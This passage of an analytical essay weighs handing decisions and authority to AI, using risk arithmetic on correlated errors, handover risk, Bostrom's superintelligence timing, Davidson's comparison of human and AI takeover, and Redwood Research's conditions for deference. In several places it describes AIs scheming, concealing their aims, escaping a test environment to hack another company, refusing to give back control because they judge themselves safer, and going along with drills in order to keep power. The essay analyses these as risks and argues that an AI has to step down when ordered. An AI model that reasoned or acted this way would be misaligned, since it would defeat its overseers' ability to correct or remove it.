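A fault shared by many machines is also easier to correct than one shared by many people. Waymo could change all 3,067 cars in under two weeks once it had a solution, but nobody could as quickly correct every human driver in Austin who passes school buses. After the power cut, the company said it could now send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The cars would then no longer need to send a query about each dark traffic light.

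This advantage has two limits. The connection that delivers a correction to every copy can also deliver a new fault, as it did in both the school-bus error and the CrowdStrike crash. A correction also usually comes after at least one failure, which is tolerable if the failure is a traffic jam but not if it is a nuclear launch.

### Different models and slower releases

CrowdStrike promised after the crash to release such updates in stages. If a fault has a 90 percent chance of being caught while only 1 percent of copies have the new version, a faulty release reaches 10.9 percent of copies on average instead of all of them. Most software companies can release updates this way cheaply. Staged releases help much less with faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as a real nuclear attack.

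Using different models helps too, but less than people might expect. If two models err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors correlate at ρ,

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each err in 1 percent of cases would both err in 0.01 percent if their errors were independent. At the correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, both would err in 0.43 percent, so the second model would catch little more than half of the first one's mistakes. If the second model instead erred in 5 percent of cases, but its errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the first model's, both would err in 0.20 percent. A less accurate model can therefore be a better check, though it would also wrongly object to more correct answers. These correlations come from tests on which the models erred fairly often, and they could be higher or lower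 for rare mistakes.

Models from different makers do not necessarily make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found, contrary to its hypothesis, that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the first model. The gains were larger when a model that tended to withhold a verdict was paired with one that gave verdicts more readily. The experiment tested only six arrangements, but it suggests that buyers should measure how often models make the same errors before relying on one to check another.

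Designers also have to decide what happens when two models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway controls that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. For a nuclear warning, the equivalent would be to wait and look for other evidence. This protects against errors that only one model makes, but not when both make the same error.

### How much extra safety to demand

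The beta factor can turn all this into a number. Let β be the share of a decider's errors that everyone in the group makes at once, and let *m* be how many times worse a joint failure is than the same number of separate errors. If each decider errs with probability *p*, and a separate error does one unit of harm, the expected loss per decision is *p*(1 + β(*m* − 1)). For an AI to match people on expected loss, its error rate must be lower than theirs by a factor of

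(1 + β_AI(m − 1)) / (1 + β_human(m − 1))

| Harm of a joint failure, compared with separate errors | AI shares all its errors, people share none | AI shares half its errors, people share a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The same | As safe as people | As safe as people |
| Twice as bad | 2 times as safe | 1.4 times |
| 10 times as bad | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times as bad | 100 times | 4.6 times |

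The AI in the opening example is twice as safe as the leaders it replaces. If the leaders' errors were independent, the AI would be worth having only if a joint failure were at most twice as bad as 100 separate errors.

In the last column, the required margin never goes above five, however bad a joint failure is. People who share even a tenth of their errors also fail together sometimes, and when joint failures cause most of the harm, the margin depends on how often each side has them. The largest margin that correlation can justify is therefore β for the AI divided by β for people. Anyone who wants an AI to be 100 times as safe because its errors are correlated must assume that people share at most 1 percent of theirs, which seems unlikely for leaders who read the same intelligence.

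A supporter of parity could accept this margin, which differs from job to job. A government that used one model to plan evacuations in every region should demand a margin or use several models. Where one error does all the harm, *m* is below 1, and correlation is no reason to demand extra safety.

Nobody has measured β for leaders. Surveys like Friedman's, in which many officials answer the same questions, contain some of the data. Researchers could give those questions to several AI systems, then count how often nearly all the officials get the same question wrong and how often nearly all the AI systems do. Comparing the two counts would give a rough ratio, at least for ordinary judgments.

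## Whether authority given to AI can be taken back

A fault that every copy of an AI shares does limited damage if people can switch the AI off and do the work themselves. An agency that lets an AI decide benefit claims can give the claims back to its caseworkers. But a country might be unable to take back authority from an AI that guards the country's computer networks, writes the software that monitors the AI and designs the AI's successor.

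### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts about AI, distinguished a trust handoff, which puts AIs where they could seize control, from a decision handoff, which lets them make the decisions. Both can be small. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program, and wouldn't notice if it left a security hole, has handed over some trust. If the programmer also accepts every suggestion after a two-second glance, the AI is making the decisions too. At the other extreme, AIs might negotiate a treaty that a human committee still has to approve, but the committee no longer objects because the AIs have talked it out of every objection it has raised.

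People can hand over decisions without losing the ability to take them back, and the reverse is also possible. A charity's board might hire a director who takes bigger risks than the board would, but who would never lie to it or refuse to leave. The board has handed over many decisions and can still get them back. A president, on the other hand, could make every launch decision personally while an AI runs the networks that carry the orders. Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons are mostly about decisions, so a government could keep its promise even if an AI could block its orders.

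People can take decisions back from an obedient AI by telling it to stop. If an AI resists their attempt to take trust back, they have to defeat it, and they may not be able to once they have handed over enough trust.

Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of powerful AI to trust it too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to let it make decisions too late, long after human approval has become mostly an obstacle. For a while, AIs could seize control if they tried, but couldn't use their abilities on problems they would solve better than people. Kokotajlo isn't confident about this. The forecast about trust is more convincing, because each new permission looks minor and saves somebody work. AIs can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as an OpenAI model did when it broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to look for the answers. But decisions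 may pass to AI earlier than Kokotajlo expects. In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a military operation even though nobody had chosen to delegate anything.

### A one-time risk against a yearly one

Suppose human leaders have a yearly risk *h* of causing a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and an AI in their place would have a lower yearly risk *h′*. The handover also carries a one-time risk *p* that the AI turns out to be dangerous and nobody can remove it. Over *T* years, human leaders avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *h*)ᵀ, and the AI does so with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *h′*)ᵀ. The two are equal when

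p = 1 − ((1 − h)/(1 − h′))ᵀ

With the figures from the fixed-limit example (*h* is 0.5 percent, *h′* is 0.05 percent and *T* is 50 years), the break-even value of *p*, the chance of losing control for good, is about 20 percent. This is slightly below the 22 percent chance of catastrophe under human control.

Making the AI even safer from year to year would hardly change the result. If the AI never caused a war, the break-even risk would rise only to 22 percent. The length of the period matters much more, since the break-even risk is 4.4 percent over 10 years and 36 percent over 100.

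A country that passes this test might still be wrong to hand over authority now, for example, if the handover risk is 10 percent today but five more years of safety research would halve it.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Humans keep authority throughout | 22 percent |
| Hand over now, with *p* at 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Wait five years, then hand over with *p* at 5 percent | 9 percent |

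Handing over now is much better than never doing so, but waiting is better still. The five-year delay is better than handing over now if it lowers *p* from 10 percent to below about 8 percent. This threshold is the same for any *T* of five years or more, because the later years are equally risky on either plan. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If research cut *p* by a tenth every year, the best time to hand over would be after eight years, when *p* had fallen to 4.3 percent.

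The example treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which probably makes the handover look better than it should. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, while a hostile AI might kill everyone or rule forever. If losing control to an AI is ten times as bad as a nuclear war, the break-even risk falls from 20 percent to 2 percent.

It also assumes that human leaders never get safer. If better sensors and more time to decide halved their yearly risk, the break-even risk would be 9.5 percent. Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely. If the risk under human leaders is 0.1 percent a year, at the low end of those estimates, and an AI is still ten times as safe, the break-even risk is 4.4 percent.

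Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*, which depends partly on whether people can take authority back. If they could detect and remove half of all dangerous AIs in time, an AI with a 40 percent chance of being dangerous would have a *p* of 20 percent. But they would probably catch the clumsy ones and miss those that hid their intentions.

### Superintelligence as surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much bolder comparison of the same kind, likening the building of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, from which 170,000 people die every day.

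In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds (about 0.07 percent a year), people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

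Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk of extinction. The simple model allows only two choices, launching now or never, and it ignores everyone who isn't born yet. In a second model, people can wait while the technology gets safer. According to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, when the risk would be about 19 percent.

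The results also depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If the risk is 50 percent and will never fall, launching at once gives the longest expected life. But if people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the best choice is never to launch.

In later versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes, and concludes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

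Critics have objected mainly to what the models leave out. In comments on the online version, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things besides a long and good life, including that the world doesn't end. Kulveit also thought the surgery comparison gave a planner a choice that belongs to the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform the patient's choice without replacing it, and that the paper works through one moral view, not necessarily the right one. Another commenter noted that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments, too, mostly serve people who are already alive. That is true of their budgets, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

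Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one alive.

Häggström objects more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*, calling the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion while disowning it. This accusation seems unfair, because Bostrom states the restriction openly and repeatedly. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That demand is harder to answer, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation would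 clearly lengthen the patient's life.

Bostrom recommends fairly short waits because he counts ordinary deaths during the wait as a harm. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, this corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 2.5 percent, five times the human risk of catastrophe in the break-even example. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, recommends a much longer wait. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power among more companies and countries.

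Suppose launching superintelligence in 2030 would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk below 48 percent, counting only catastrophes and treating the launch as a handover to an AI with the yearly risks above. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, the threshold is 37 percent. A decade of serious research might well achieve either reduction, so the case for this delay doesn't depend entirely on which deaths people count.

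Most of the benefits Bostrom describes come from medicine, and an AI wouldn't need control of an army to find a cure for ageing. It could advise scientists, who would test its ideas. The surgery argument therefore supports building such an AI much more than it supports obeying it, although an AI that capable might be able to take authority that nobody gave it.

### If someone is going to seize power

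Keeping AI under human control is also dangerous, because a person could use an obedient AI to seize power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that this could be worse than an AI seizing power. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a child. People who seize power also tend to be unusually narcissistic and ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI that managed to take over would probably also be very competent, so it might avoid some disastrous mistakes.

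Davidson accepts that the comparison has to be between the humans and AIs that would actually take over, not average ones. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important way. People also know roughly how human values vary, while an AI's values could be almost anything.

In an invented example, each possible ruler gets a score for how well people would live under them. Out of 100 humans, 90 are decent and score 5, and 10 are cruel and score −10. Out of 100 AIs, 95 are kind and score 8, and 5 have goals that leave no room for people and score −50. All the bad rulers would seize power if they could, but only some of the good ones would.

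| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 100 humans | 3.5 |
| All 100 AIs | 5.1 |
| Humans who would seize power (10 decent, 10 cruel) | −2.5 |
| AIs that would seize power (5 kind, 5 hostile) | −21 |
| AIs that would seize power (45 kind, 5 hostile) | 2.2 |

The average AI is better than the average human, but the AIs that seize power could be far worse or somewhat better, depending on how many kind AIs would do so. Davidson expects quite a few would, because an AI might take over when its training to obey has failed but its training to be kind has mostly worked. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

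The evidence for this is thin. Davidson judges AI values largely from today's chatbots, and concedes that companies will train future systems much more on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. An AI can also behave well while people are able to correct it, then behave differently once they no longer can. Nearly all human tyrants, despite the terrible things they did, wanted other people to exist, and an AI might not.

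Even if Davidson is right, the argument compares two usurpers, and gives an elected government with courts and a free press no reason to hand its authority to an AI. It does suggest that if a government's AI obeys whoever holds the right password, the handover risk *p* should include the chance that the wrong person gets the password. Requiring several independent officials to approve any change to the AI's instructions would reduce that risk without giving the AI more freedom.

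### What deferring to AI would require

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the qualities an AI would need before people could safely leave almost everything to it, including designing later AIs and choosing a strategy for avoiding disaster. The AI must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's goals while working against them. It must do its best even on work nobody can check, and show good judgment on questions where feedback is poor or never comes. It must also stay "corrigible", meaning that a chosen group of humans can still correct it. Humans would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how the Earth should be governed.

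These conditions are hard to meet for an AI that handles wars and crises, where leaders may never learn whether they chose well. The hope is that the first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect, because if they were good enough, they would make their successors more trustworthy, and those would improve the next ones. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference".

Suppose the first AI has a 5 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong. If each new generation halves the risk, the total risk over ten generations is just under 10 percent. If the risk stays at 5 percent per generation, the total is 40 percent, and most of it comes from successors that the people who approved the first AI never saw.

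Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, roughly that of the best human experts, rather than waiting for the most capable AI available. Less capable AIs are easier to check and probably less likely to scheme, and they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. They could spend some of the time this saves judging whether to trust a more capable successor.

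Redwood Research guesses that, with a good start and around a month's lead over rivals, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. But getting a good start is much of the difficulty. If there is an 80 percent chance of a good start, a good start succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a bad start always ends in disaster, the total risk is 28 percent. This is above the 20 percent break-even risk in the earlier example. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Redwood Research considers a rushed handover extremely dangerous and would much prefer to have more time.

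People can also defer to AIs on only some tasks. For example, they could let AIs do safety research but make the strategic choices themselves until later AIs prove better at them. This keeps more of the handover reversible, but rivals who defer completely might move much faster.

### Handing decisions back

An AI might return authority voluntarily. It might decide that people had handed it over too hastily or without enough public agreement. It might finish a limited job, such as ending an arms race, or find that it couldn't become more capable while remaining trustworthy. Some AIs might recognise that their own goals were wrong and say so. All of these cases require an AI that is honest at least about its own limits, so voluntary return is less likely from a dishonest AI, which people would have more need to remove.

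A well-meaning AI could also refuse to hand back control. If it correctly estimated that human leaders were ten times as likely as it was to start a nuclear war, it would expect people to die as a result of stepping down. The AI would then be applying the parity argument itself. An AI that only minimises expected loss would keep its authority for as long as it was, by its own estimate, the safer decision-maker. To be removable, it has to step down when the right people tell it to, even if it expects the result to be worse.

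If authority were taken back from AI, people would have to be able to do the work themselves. After a handover, officials would mostly review what AIs proposed and answer questions about what people want. That would keep them involved, but reviewing a plan is much easier than making one under pressure and carrying it out. Because officials learned to judge difficult work partly by doing it, their reviews might sound competent for years after they could no longer take over.

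Suppose 100 officials have handled real crises, and 5 percent of those remaining leave each year. If an AI handles every new crisis, 36 officials with that experience will be left after 20 years and 8 after 50. The loss of experience may be smaller for presidents than for the staff who advise them, because presidents already take office without having managed a nuclear alarm.

Lost skill also weakens the case for ever taking authority back. If the yearly risk under human leaders rose from 0.5 to 2 percent because nobody had any practice, an AI whose risk had grown twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1 percent, would still look like the safer choice.

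Governments can slow this down in areas with many similar decisions. If caseworkers get 10 percent of benefit claims wrong and an AI gets 5 percent wrong, the error rates used earlier, an agency that left a random tenth of claims to caseworkers would make one more mistake in every 200 claims than if the AI decided them all. In return, it would keep trained staff and could keep comparing their decisions with the AI's. Military staffs would have to rely on exercises, which are a weaker substitute because they can't reproduce the fear and confusion of a real attack.

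### Terms, rivals and death

Human leaders are dangerous too, but most of them eventually lose power. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or support a rival, and all dictators die. Stalin died in March 1953, and later that month the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners.

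An AI has no natural lifespan, and copies of it could replace human officials who might have resisted it. A human dictator with obedient AI soldiers would also escape some of these limits on power, which is one reason to take Davidson's warning seriously.

Governments could try to give AIs artificial versions of these limits. For example, the law could make an AI's authority expire every five years unless parliament renewed it. But replacing the AI with a new model each time would add a new handover risk. Over ten terms, a 2.2 percent risk per handover adds up to 20 percent, the level at which a single 50-year handover broke even. Renewing the same AI would avoid most of that risk, but if parliament always renewed it, the five-year term would hardly limit the AI's authority.

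Rival AIs could watch one another, but shared training might lead them to miss the same problems, and they might cooperate more easily with each other than with people. A separate group of people could control the power supply and the means of shutting the AI down. They would need their own sources of information, because otherwise the AI could persuade them that everything was fine.

A government could also practise taking authority back by running everything without the AI for one week a year. With the yearly risks in the main example, this would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe over 50 years. The drills would keep some officials in practice and reveal systems that no longer worked without the AI. However, an AI that intended to keep power could cooperate with every drill, since it would know it would get its authority back the following week.
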